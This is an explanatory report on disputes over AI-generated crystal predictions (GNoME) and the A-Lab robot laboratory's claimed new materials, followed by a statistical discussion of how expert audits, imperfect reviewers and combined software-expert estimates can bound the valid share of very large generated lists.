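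Recalculating with r²SCAN can't show whether the metals in a predicted crystal would mix, which was the two chemists' main concern, because the calculation uses the same ordered cell at absolute zero. Lanthanides were their standard example of metals that mix, yet in Aduru's analysis crystals containing lanthanides lost their stable status less often than the others (11.8% against 14.8%).

A larger comparison partly supports both DeepMind and the chemists on novelty. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas that the ICSD has recorded since 1980. None of the GNoME formulas appeared in the ICSD set, and only 3.6% of the entries had a combination of elements found there. But 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to one. GNoME's novelty therefore lies mainly in which elements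 fill the positions, which DeepMind intended and the chemists criticized. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit on novelty because the public release is a curated selection. The comparison also counts terbium plus samarium as a new combination even where a chemist would expect the two to mix.

Nobody has yet counted how many entries have atoms that would really mix. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) explains that researchers have found most known cases by detailed manual analysis, and that listing every possible ordering of every known disordered compound would take too much computation. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a cruder test based on atomic size. Of 45,195 GNoME structures, 39,067 (86%) contained at least two metals whose atoms differ in radius by less than 15%. Such metals can mix, but similar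 size alone doesn't mean they will.

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network on the ICSD to predict from a formula whether different elements will share positions in the crystal. It was right for 90% of the crystals held back for testing, while labeling every crystal as ordered would have been right for 65%. They also found some form of disorder in 47% of all ICSD entries, so a list of only ordered crystals leaves out a large part of real chemistry.

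In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 three-element compounds that other databases listed as stable or nearly stable. None came from GNoME's list, but those databases rely on the same kind of DFT calculation. The team melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction.

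Only three of the 34 were both previously unreported and in a predicted lowest-energy structure. Ten formed a disordered version, in which elements shared positions that were separate in the prediction, and eleven broke up into other compounds. The network that Jakob and colleagues built had given nine of the ten disordered compounds a greater than 50% chance of disorder, and the three successes 20% or less.

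Three in 34 is about 9%, but that isn't an estimate of GNoME's base rate, because the compounds came from other lists, the team picked ones that suited arc melting, and a different recipe might have worked for some of the failures. Di Gianluca and colleagues also cite a search in which Gautier and colleagues kept to one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 they attempted. Cheetham told 404 Media in 2024 that GNoME's general method probably worked quite well but needed to focus much more on specific needs.

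## What did rechecking find in the robot laboratory's 41 new materials?

Making a predicted crystal tests the prediction more directly than recalculating its energy. In November 2023, the month GNoME was announced, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder led the team, and the authors included two of GNoME's developers, Merchant and Cubuk. Other chemists rechecked the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The authors have since withdrawn the claim of novelty but maintain that the A-Lab made 36 of the compounds.

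### How the A-Lab made and identified compounds

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, one of the two databases that GNoME started from, and checked their stability against a similar database from Google DeepMind. They chose compounds on or very near the convex hull that the Materials Project marked as theoretical because the ICSD had no entry for them. They left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and any formula that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were expected to be stable in air, and the team picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

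For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, mostly by analogy with similar known compounds. A second model proposed a heating temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern in an eight-minute scan.

Software analysed the pattern in two steps. First, a neural network identified the compounds that were probably in the powder. The team trained a separate network for each target, using simulated patterns of known compounds with the same elements and the pattern calculated for the target. A second program then confirmed the result by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the whole pattern that a proposed mixture should give, then adjusts details such as unit-cell size and the amount of each compound until the calculated and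 measured patterns match as closely as possible. Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement program on eight measured patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. When the automatic fit was poor, people analysed the pattern by hand.

If the target made up more than half of the product by weight, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise, another program used the results to plan the next attempt. For example, the first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. Reacting these to form the target would release only 0.008 electronvolt per atom. The program had recorded which pairs of ingredients led to these compounds, so it tried other pairs. One of them formed a different intermediate compound, which would release 0.077 electronvolt per atom when it reacted to form the target, and the next product was 75% target.

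The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 130 (37%) produced their targets. It made 41 of its 58 targets (71%). The researchers made two more by regrinding a product or using a higher temperature, for a total of 43. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis.

### Four kinds of error

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, offered to work with him on a fuller check. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), discusses all 43 products, including the two made with human help. The researchers reconstructed the diffraction data from plots in the original paper's supplement, and they acknowledge that the reconstructed data are lower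 in quality than the original measurements.

By the A-Lab team's own figures, seven of the 43 products contained less than 50% of the target. Leeman and colleagues classified the errors in the other 36:

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted, although chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
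| Very poor fit between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| Fit made with a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ |

Some products had several errors, and only one had none. Based on the 24 products in the table's first row, the critics think two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds. The table lists no other error for 13 of those 24, so a better fit to the predicted structure would not have answered the objection to them.

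The poor fits left strong peaks unexplained. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the critics could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were leftover ingredients, and a third was a barium tin oxide that made up 44% of the powder. The fourth, at 21%, had the same proportions of elements as the target, but its tin and zirconium were mixed at random. Even if it counts as the target, 21% is far below the A-Lab's own threshold of 50%.

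Szymanski and colleagues made the eight changes of structure deliberately. They had explained in their paper that when they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target and still counted a match as a success. Leeman and colleagues object that this changes the prediction to suit the result, and that in most of these cases the disordered version was already in the ICSD.

The critics accept that the A-Lab may have made three compounds as predicted, a success rate of 5%. All three were in the literature by the time the paper came out, so the critics conclude that it contained no new materials. The fits for two of the three were so poor that the critics found the identifications believable mainly because the compounds were already known.

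The third is CaFe₂P₂O₉, which the A-Lab made by changing its recipe. It is the only one of the 43 products in which the critics found no significant problem. Szymanski and colleagues note that mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper that appeared after the A-Lab team had submitted its own. It therefore wasn't new when the A-Lab paper came out, but it is the best evidence in the dispute that the system could make a predicted compound without a published recipe to copy.

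### Why a good fit is not proof

The compound Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ shows why matching the expected pattern may prove little. In the predicted crystal, tin and antimony occupy separate positions, but chemists had reported a compound in 1986 with the same proportions of elements in which the two share positions at random.

The tin and antimony ions in this compound have 46 electrons each, so X-rays can barely be used to tell them apart. The patterns calculated for the ordered and disordered crystals are almost identical, so the measurement isn't evidence for one over the other. The reason to favour the disordered crystal is that chemists had already made it from these elements. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's data with that compound and some tin oxide, and concluded that this was the more likely explanation, though they did not show that the ordered crystal was absent.

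In other cases, X-rays can distinguish an ordered arrangement of metals from a random one. If the magnesium and nickel in Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two products made with human help, were ordered as predicted, its X-ray pattern should have an extra peak near 21.1°. The measured pattern lacks that peak. It looks like the pattern of a well-known series of mixed crystals, in which magnesium oxide and nickel oxide combine in any proportion and the metals are arranged at random.

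The size of the unit cell shows how much of the metal is nickel. The edge of the cell is 4.214 ångströms long in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and it shrinks almost evenly as nickel replaces magnesium. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, so nickel made up about (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26% of the metal, close to the 25% the formula requires. The product therefore contained the right elements and amounts, but not in the predicted arrangement.

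Sometimes the team didn't measure the part of the pattern that mattered. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main sign of order would be a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have made a new material must test the alternatives, including leftover ingredients, simpler compounds of the same elements and disordered versions of the target. The new material has to explain the data better than any realistic mixture of these.

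They also warn against judging a fit by a single number. A slightly wrong peak shape can worsen that number as much as a missing peak, although the missing peak may rule out the proposed structure. The A-Lab's refinement program was vulnerable to this problem because its developers had trained it to minimise such a number in as few steps as possible.

### Ceder's reply

Ceder answered Palgrave's first criticisms in a LinkedIn post in December 2023 (Chemistry World, 2024). He provided more data and argued that it confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He had no doubt that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". His group also argued that the system was a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, before human chemists improve the recipe and study the material.

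This reasonably answers the complaint that the fits were crude, since a rough automatic reading could still be useful if it were usually right. But the critics' main complaint was that the readings were wrong. They replied that the data did not prove that the new materials could be made, and that in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data could mean the synthesis had failed.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was "worthy of high-level publication". But she agreed with the critics that the software had mistaken variants of known compounds for new ones. Until developers train such systems to handle mixed positions, she said, a knowledgeable person has to work out what the robots have made.

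### What the authors conceded

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* (2026) in *Nature* more than two years after the paper. They say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed the word "novel" from the title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data.

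| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Total made, including two with human help | 43 (74%) | 38 (67%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

The number 36 appears in both the correction and the critics' table by coincidence. The critics' 36 products include Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds made with human help, but none of these three is among the 36 in the correction.

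The explanation that "novel" only meant new to the platform is hard to reconcile with the original article, which said that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. But in the corrected supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list an earlier report of the same compound or a closely related one for 44 of the 57 targets. Some of these reports are exact matches and others describe compounds with somewhat different proportions, so the list doesn't show that all 44 were known, but it does show that most of the chemistry was familiar.

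The same list suggests that the A-Lab did much better with targets that had a known relative. If the four inconclusive products and the two made with human help count as successes, the team obtained 38 of these 44 targets (86%), but only 4 of the other 13 (31%). Szymanski and colleagues had found that recipes worked more often when the target closely resembled a known compound. The difference could also arise if the robots sometimes made the known relative and the software misidentified it as the target. Either way, the overall success rate of 63% is probably too optimistic for compounds unlike any that chemists have made.

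### What remains in dispute

The two sides still disagree about what was in the powders. For the correction, the authors refitted the diffraction patterns by hand. They checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks and, if so, compared the two fits. They report that in 36 of the 40 remaining cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. In the other four, X-ray diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from known compounds. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis after the original article was published.

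This test is much stronger than the automatic one, and it partly meets the demand that the authors rule out alternatives. The authors also had the original measurements, while the critics worked from plots. Leeman and colleagues published their analysis two years before the correction, so their figures don't reflect the new fits.

But the two sides define success differently. The corrected article counts a synthesis as successful if it produces "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target. The authors argue that this is fair because databases of calculated crystals list an ordered version even of compounds that form with some disorder. By this standard, the A-Lab could succeed by making what the critics would call a known disordered material. Part of the gap between 36 successes out of 40 and the critics' 3 out of 43 may therefore come from different definitions rather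 than different readings of the data.

Leeman and colleagues reject the broader definition. They point out that order affects properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction, so a calculation for the ordered crystal may not describe the disordered one. As with GNoME's TbSmSeO₂, the right standard depends on whether the claim is about one exact arrangement of atoms or only a compound with those elements in those proportions. Earlier chemists had already shown the second, weaker claim to be true for many of the A-Lab's compounds.

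The critics may also have misjudged some compounds. They thought the A-Lab's KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ was probably a known disordered version of the target. But the corrected supplement cites a 1991 neutron and X-ray study that found sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered in a nearly identical compound. If that study is right, the A-Lab may well have made the ordered crystal, although it would still not have been new.

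The two sides also use different standards of purity. The new fits test whether the target was present, and the researchers who made them acknowledge that many samples contained prominent by-products. Chemists who report a new material normally try to make a nearly pure sample, because measuring the elements in a mixture gives only an average over everything in it. Leeman and colleagues want the elemental composition measured for every claimed new material. Neutron diffraction can sometimes distinguish elements that X-rays can't.

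This extra work slows a laboratory whose main advantage is speed. The corrected article says the A-Lab's software generally identifies the main compound in a powder reliably, but may not determine what else is in a mixture. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people still have to analyse the products, a robot laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

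## What can a small expert audit prove about a very large list?

The A-Lab's developers and critics spent more than two years arguing over about 40 powders. Nobody will study each of GNoME's 384,870 crystals that closely, so experts can only judge the list's quality from a sample. A small random sample can be strong evidence for some claims about a huge list and almost useless for others.

### Ten draws and no novel compound

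Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random, matched each one to a known structure, and wrote that they had yet to find a strikingly novel compound. That leaves open how many the list could still contain.

If a share *p* of the entries is strikingly novel, the probability that one draw is not novel is 1 − *p*, and the probability that ten draws include no novel entries is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. If 1% of the entries were novel, or about 3,800 crystals, ten draws would include none of them 90% of the time. If 10% were novel, ten draws would still include none 35% of the time. This probability falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 26%.

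Statisticians get an upper bound on *p* by rejecting every value that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 25.9%. Given the ten draws, the list could therefore still contain as many as about 99,600 novel compounds.

This bound is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The two-sided form allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the upper limit for zero in ten to 31%. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that statisticians call the interval exact because it captures the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is. This guarantee makes it wider than the best approximate intervals, by roughly 1/*n* for a sample of *n*. The approximation that most introductory courses teach, *x* ± 1.96√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n*)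 for an observed share *x*, fails here because its width is zero when *x* = 0, which would mean that ten draws had proved the list contains nothing novel.

When auditors find no valid entry in *n* draws, the 95% upper bound on the share of valid entries in the list is close to 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Draws, none valid | Rule of three | Exact upper bound | Valid entries not excluded in a list of 384,870 |
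|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 99,600 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 36,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 11,400 |
| 299 | 1.0% | just under 1% | 3,800 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | just under 0.1% | 385 |

Auditors need 299 draws with no valid entries to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. A single valid entry among the 299 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. At the A-Lab's original pace, trying to make 299 crystals would take about three months, and 2,995 would take nearly two and a half years.

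The ten draws are much better evidence for another of the chemists' claims, that a large fraction of the list uses known structures. Ten matches out of ten give a lower bound of 74%, or about 285,000 entries, which is strong evidence that most entries have known relatives. They are weak evidence that no entry is novel, because up to 26% of the list could still be.

The ten draws also don't refute the GNoME developers' published count of more than 45,500 new structural prototypes. If each prototype had one entry in the list, about 12% of the entries would have a new structure, and ten random draws would include none of those entries 28% of the time.

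### Why the length of the list hardly matters

Ten entries can be informative about GNoME's list even though they are less than 0.003% of it. The chance that a draw finds a novel entry depends on the share of novel entries, which is the same for 26 in 100 as for 26,000 in 100,000. The length of the list matters only because auditors don't draw the same entry twice, so each draw slightly changes the share among the remaining entries. If ten draws find none, the upper bound on the share is 24% for a list of 100, 25.7% for a list of 1,000 and 25.9% for GNoME's.

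The same percentage represents more entries in a longer list. If at most 1% of entries are valid, a list of 1,000 could contain up to ten valid entries, while GNoME's could contain more than 3,800. For someone hoping to find one outstanding battery material, that number matters more than the percentage.

Auditors who expect a mixture of valid and invalid entries need a different calculation. Thulin's approximation for the full width *d* of an exact 95% interval is

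*d* ≈ 3.92√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) + 1/*n*.

If about half the list is valid, an interval 10 percentage points wide takes about 400 draws, and one 5 points wide takes almost 1,600. If the valid share is near 5%, about 330 draws give an interval 5 points wide. The formula for the number of draws does not include the length of the list.

### Random draws, chosen examples and complete rechecks

These bounds assume that every entry had the same chance of selection. Cheetham and Seshadri call their ten entries random but don't describe how they drew them. Drawing them with a random-number generator would justify the calculation. A person who scrolls through a file and stops now and then might favour formulas that look odd or familiar.

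The 250 archive entries that the chemists read can't lower the bound, because the chemists didn't choose them at random. Finding nothing novel in 250 randomly chosen entries would lower it to 1.2%.

Hand-picked examples can show that a kind of entry exists, but not how common it is. One impossible fluoride refutes the claim that every entry is chemically plausible, and one independently made crystal refutes the claim that none is real. A sample from the top of a ranking also can't show how common successes are in the whole list. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports a 44% success rate in the laboratory for compounds that researchers chose from millions because a model rated them most likely to succeed. That rate is useful to a chemist choosing what to make next, but the rate for the millions of other candidates could be far lower.

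A complete recheck has no sampling error. Szymanski and colleagues reanalysed all 40 of the A-Lab's remaining reported successes and confirmed 36, so the confirmed share of those 40 is exactly 90% under their definition of success. The exact 95% interval around 36 of 40 describes uncertainty about future runs, not about the products already checked. If the A-Lab kept making similar targets in the same way, the long-run share of its reported successes that would pass the same recheck plausibly lies between 76% and 97%. This forecast doesn't cover a switch to less familiar chemistry.

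The remaining doubt about the 40 is chemical, so a larger sample would not resolve it. Better measurements could resolve the four inconclusive cases, and an agreed definition of success could settle the dispute over disordered versions.

The denominator also determines what a success rate measures. For the A-Lab, 36 out of 40 is how often the software was right when it reported success, while 36 out of 57 is how often the laboratory made what it set out to make. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that robot laboratories count attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed compounds separately.

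### Sampling by model confidence

Many generators attach a confidence score to their candidates, but a plain random draw doesn't use this or anything else the developer already knows about each entry. Auditors can instead divide the list into bands by score, called strata, and draw at random within each band. They then weight each band's result by its share of the list.

Suppose that a fifth of a list has high scores and is 60% valid, three tenths has middling scores and is 20% valid, and half has low scores and is 2% valid. Overall, 19% of the list is valid. A plain random sample of 400 entries estimates this to within about 3.8 percentage points. If auditors instead randomly sample 80, 120 and 200 entries from the three bands, in proportion to their sizes, the margin shrinks to 3.2 points. A plain random sample would need about 580 entries to be as precise. Stratifying helps because it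 prevents the sample from containing too many high-scoring entries by chance.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on collections of language-model answers that people had already judged. They hid the human verdicts, revealed only those each method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the value calculated from all the verdicts. Dividing the answers into ten score bands and sampling each band in proportion to its size worked well. Also using the scores to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests.

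Auditors could also check more entries in the bands where they expect verdicts to vary most. Liu and colleagues found that this helped more in some collections but made the estimate worse in others. The method assigned too few checks where the scores were confident but human verdicts varied a lot. The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling.

Results from language-model answers may not carry over to crystals. GNoME's networks predict calculated energy, which may have little to do with novelty, so an audit of novelty would probably gain more from strata based on chemistry, such as whether an entry contains two metals that tend to mix.

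### Mistakes and disagreements among auditors

So far the calculations have treated the auditors as infallible. Suppose instead that, like the filters discussed earlier, they have a false-rejection rate *F* and an invalid-rejection rate *R*. If the true share of valid entries is *p*, the auditors will accept a share *a* = *p*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *R*). Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

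*p* = (*a* − (1 − *R*)) / (*R* − *F*).

If auditors accept 20% of a sample, with *F* = 10% and *R* = 90%, the corrected share is (0.20 − 0.10)/0.80 = 12.5%, and about 44% of the entries they accepted are invalid. If they accepted only 8%, the formula would give −2.5%, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens when the accepted share is lower than the rate of false acceptances. Chance or a wrong value for *R* can cause it.

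Auditors have to estimate *F* and *R* from cases with known answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a language model that accepts 30% of the items it judges, with *R* = 70% and *F* = 10%. The corrected share of valid items is zero, because the model would accept 30% of a list with nothing valid in it. An interval for that share less than 10 percentage points wide would take about 200 cases with known answers, even if the model judged an unlimited number of items.

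This extra uncertainty can make a low rate indistinguishable from zero. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) discusses a survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive, with an exact interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. But the test's accuracy in people without the disease was estimated from only 371 samples. After accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate, all but one of the methods compared gave an interval for prevalence that included zero.

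The 26% bound on novel compounds also depends on *F*. If the auditors never mistake a familiar compound for a novel one but overlook half of the novel ones, the ten draws only show that *p* is below 52%. If they recognise only one in five, finding none in ten draws doesn't rule out any value of *p*, because that result would be fairly likely even if every entry were novel. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that judges other AI agents, similarly concludes that when a judge misses most cases, a report of zero cases can't set an upper limit on the true number without independent human checks.

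As experts, Cheetham and Seshadri probably wouldn't miss half of the novel compounds, but nobody has measured their error rates on this task. The 74% bound depends on how often they mistakenly find a known relative for a new crystal.

Enlarging the sample doesn't correct these errors. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* describes an automated check of 50,000 GNoME structures that flagged 0.73% as versions of disordered crystals. The sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the check can flag a structure only if it finds a possible disordered parent among known experimental crystals, so the paper treats 0.73% as a lower bound. Careful expert examination of ten entries may be better evidence about disorder than an insensitive automated scan of 50,000.

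Experts may also disagree about what counts as valid. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that each time, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Matching a crystal to a known structure is less subjective than selecting conference papers, but deciding whether a compound is "strikingly novel" may be at least as subjective.

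### Faults that run in families

Related crystals often share the same fault. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) examined 150 GNoME entries that failed a plausibility rule and had more distinct atomic positions than expected. Of these, 113 contained a pair of elements similar enough to merge, such as zirconium and hafnium.

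The researchers used DFT to compare the possible ways of arranging the elements in 23 such entries. Rearranging them typically changed the energy by 0.0001 electronvolt per atom, compared with 0.036 in ten crystals known from experiments. In 18 of the 23 entries, but none of the ten experimental crystals, the differences were too small to maintain the predicted order at room temperature. This strongly supports the two chemists' explanation of the unusual symmetries. But 113 out of 150 isn't an estimate for the whole list, because the sample included only entries that had already failed the rule.

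A simple random sample remains valid when entries share faults, because each draw is still independent of the others. Shared faults matter when auditors draw whole groups of related entries, such as neighbouring entries in a file, which may have similar chemistry. Suppose an audit covers 30 families of ten crystals, with a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts within a family. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 crystals provide about as much information as 55 independent draws. If none is valid, the upper bound on the share of valid crystals in the list is about 5% instead of 1%.

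Auditors can also make the same mistake across many related entries. A chemist who assumes that two particular metals always mix will misjudge every entry in which they don't, and will repeat the mistake when more entries are sampled. But a careful experiment on one pair of metals can improve judgments about thousands of entries.

### Combining software with a few expert checks

Software can judge every entry in a list but may be biased, and experts, who are more reliable, can judge only a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the expert sample to measure the software's average error, then subtracts that error from the software's result for the whole list. The basic idea comes from survey sampling.

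Suppose software judges 100,000 crystals and accepts 23% of them. Experts check a random sample of 400 from the full list and find that 80 are valid. The software accepted 76 of those 80, plus 12 that the experts rejected. In this sample, the software accepted 22% and the experts 20%, so the software overestimated the valid share by 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 23% gives an estimate that 21% of the full list is valid.

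For *n* expert checks and *N* entries judged by software, the 95% margin of error is 1.96√(*v*/*n* + *w*/*N*), where *v* is the variance of the software's errors and *w* is the variance of its verdicts. For a long list, *w*/*N* is close to zero. The software was wrong about only 16 of the 400 crystals, so *v* is about 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the variance of the experts' verdicts.

| Method | Estimated valid share | 95% margin (percentage points) |
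|---|---|---|
| Software alone, 100,000 entries | 23% | ±0.3 |
| Experts alone, 400 entries | 20% | ±3.9 |
| Both combined | 21% | ±2.0 |

Using software alone gives the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't include the software's bias. The combined method roughly halves the experts' margin. Experts alone would have to check about 1,600 crystals to do the same. If the software had wrongly accepted 48 of the 400 crystals and wrongly rejected 8, the combined margin would be 3.5 points, barely smaller than the experts' margin.

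*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a planning rule for a refined version of the method. The number of expert checks needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the software's verdicts and the experts'. The paper's formulas also show why the method helps less with rare items. Software that rejects 5% of valid entries and 99% of invalid ones saves about 89% of the expert checks when half the list is valid, but only about 46% when 1% is valid.

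Stratifying can also help here. In simulations, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found large gains when the software's bias or noise differed between strata, and little gain when the strata were alike.

The expert sample must come from the list itself. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if experts check a different mixture of items, such as crystals from an older, easier database. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids that bias as long as *F* and *R* are the same for both mixtures. That is a strong assumption for crystals, because software may make more mistakes in some chemical families than in others.

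### An audit protocol

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) has a reporting checklist for language models that judge other models' answers. It asks evaluators to state what they are estimating, whether they corrected for the judge's errors, how they measured those errors and which kinds of uncertainty their intervals include. Much of it also applies to crystals. A developer could publish an audit beside a list by following these steps:

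1. **Fix the list and the claim.** Freeze a version of the list and define "valid" before anyone sees the sample. For a crystal, state whether a disordered version counts.
2. **Count whatever a computer can count.** Search every entry for radioactive elements, duplicates and known formulas. These counts have no sampling error.
3. **Choose the sample size from the claim.** Plan 299 draws to show that faults affect less than 1% of the list, assuming the auditors find none, or about 400 to estimate a share near one half to within 5 points.
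4. **Draw the sample in public.** Publish the code and the random seed. Divide the list by model confidence or chemical family, and sample each stratum in proportion to its size. Report chosen examples separately, and run targeted audits for rare or deliberately hidden errors, which a random sample will probably miss.
5. **Test the auditors.** Mix in crystals whose status is already known, and hide both their identity and the model's scores. Have two experts judge each entry independently, then publish their values of *F* and *R* and how often they disagreed.
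6. **Keep the inconclusive results.** Report the valid share twice, counting inconclusive entries first as valid and then as invalid. If a laboratory attempted the crystals, give separate numbers for attempts, reported successes and confirmed compounds.
7. **Publish the verdicts with the estimate.** Give an interval for the whole list and for each large stratum, and state whether it includes the auditors' errors. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) describes a method that allows for both the sampling design and an imperfect test. Release every individual verdict, so that critics can recalculate the result under their own definition of "valid".

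## What do "discovered", "new" and "stable" claim in an announcement?

Auditors can't say what share of a list is valid until someone defines "valid". Announcements of AI discoveries often use the words "discovered", "new" and "stable" in place of a definition, and each word can mean several things that need very different evidence.

### A ladder of evidence

For a crystal, the possible claims form a rough ladder, from an entry in a file to something an engineer can use.

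| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Generated | A formula and a position for each atom |
| Computed stable | A calculated energy on or near the convex hull, with the method and the competing crystals named |
| Expected to survive at real temperatures | An estimate of free energy that allows for disorder, at the temperature where chemists would make or use the crystal |
| Synthesised | A recipe, and a product that contains the compound |
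| Structure identified | Measurements that the proposed structure explains better than known compounds do, and a measured composition |
| Absent from the literature | A dated search that covers disordered versions and close relatives |
| Shown to be useful | A measured property that matters for some application |

The order isn't strict. A literature search takes far less work than a synthesis, so it makes sense to do it first. Some real materials also don't pass every step. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts indefinitely, so a crystal above the convex hull may still be worth making. And nobody can be sure they have synthesised a compound until they have identified its structure, which is why the A-Lab's developers could count 36 successes and its critics three from the same powders.

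Cheetham and Seshadri's proposed test, that a predicted material be credible, novel and useful, fits onto this ladder. To be credible, a prediction has to be plausible at real temperatures as well as at absolute zero. Novelty requires the literature search and some judgment about which differences from known compounds are trivial. Usefulness is the top rung, and the two chemists say a compound normally needs a use to count as a material. Because nobody had demonstrated a function for any of GNoME's crystals, they conclude that its developers reported no new materials, only "a list of proposed compounds".

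Most newspaper readers would not define "material" that strictly, and part of the disagreement is only about vocabulary. But the chemists' label has the advantage of being true of every entry in the list, whatever later experiments find.

### What the three words assert

In the GNoME paper, "stable" means stable according to calculations. People outside the field are likely to think it means that a substance exists and lasts.

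Even the technical meaning of "stable" depends on the crystals used for comparison. Once GNoME's team added its own new crystals to the convex hull, about 83% of its 2.2 million structures no longer counted as stable.

"New" is harder to define. Leeman and colleagues point out that a new material must differ from every other material, which raises the question of what kind of difference counts. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, but everyone treats them as different materials because their structures differ. Mixed crystals of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, are less clear-cut because *x* can take any value from 0 to 1. If crystals with *x* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.2 are different materials, a chemist could announce any number of new ones by changing the proportions slightly. Yet small changes in composition sometimes matter. A trace of impurity barely alters silicon's diffraction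 pattern, but it changes the electrical behaviour enough to make modern electronics possible.

Leeman and colleagues ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it relates to known ones and which differences in structure, composition or other properties set it apart. The claimant must then prove those differences, rather than meet a single definition of "new". If a new crystal differs from a known disordered one only in the ordering of two metals, the claimant must show that the metals are ordered.

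This demand rules out looking only for evidence that would confirm a hypothesis, which psychologists call a positive testing strategy. It also affects how chemists should interpret a good fit. A less symmetrical structure has more adjustable numbers, so it can match a diffraction pattern more closely without being correct. Leeman and colleagues recommend choosing the more symmetrical structure when it fits about as well.

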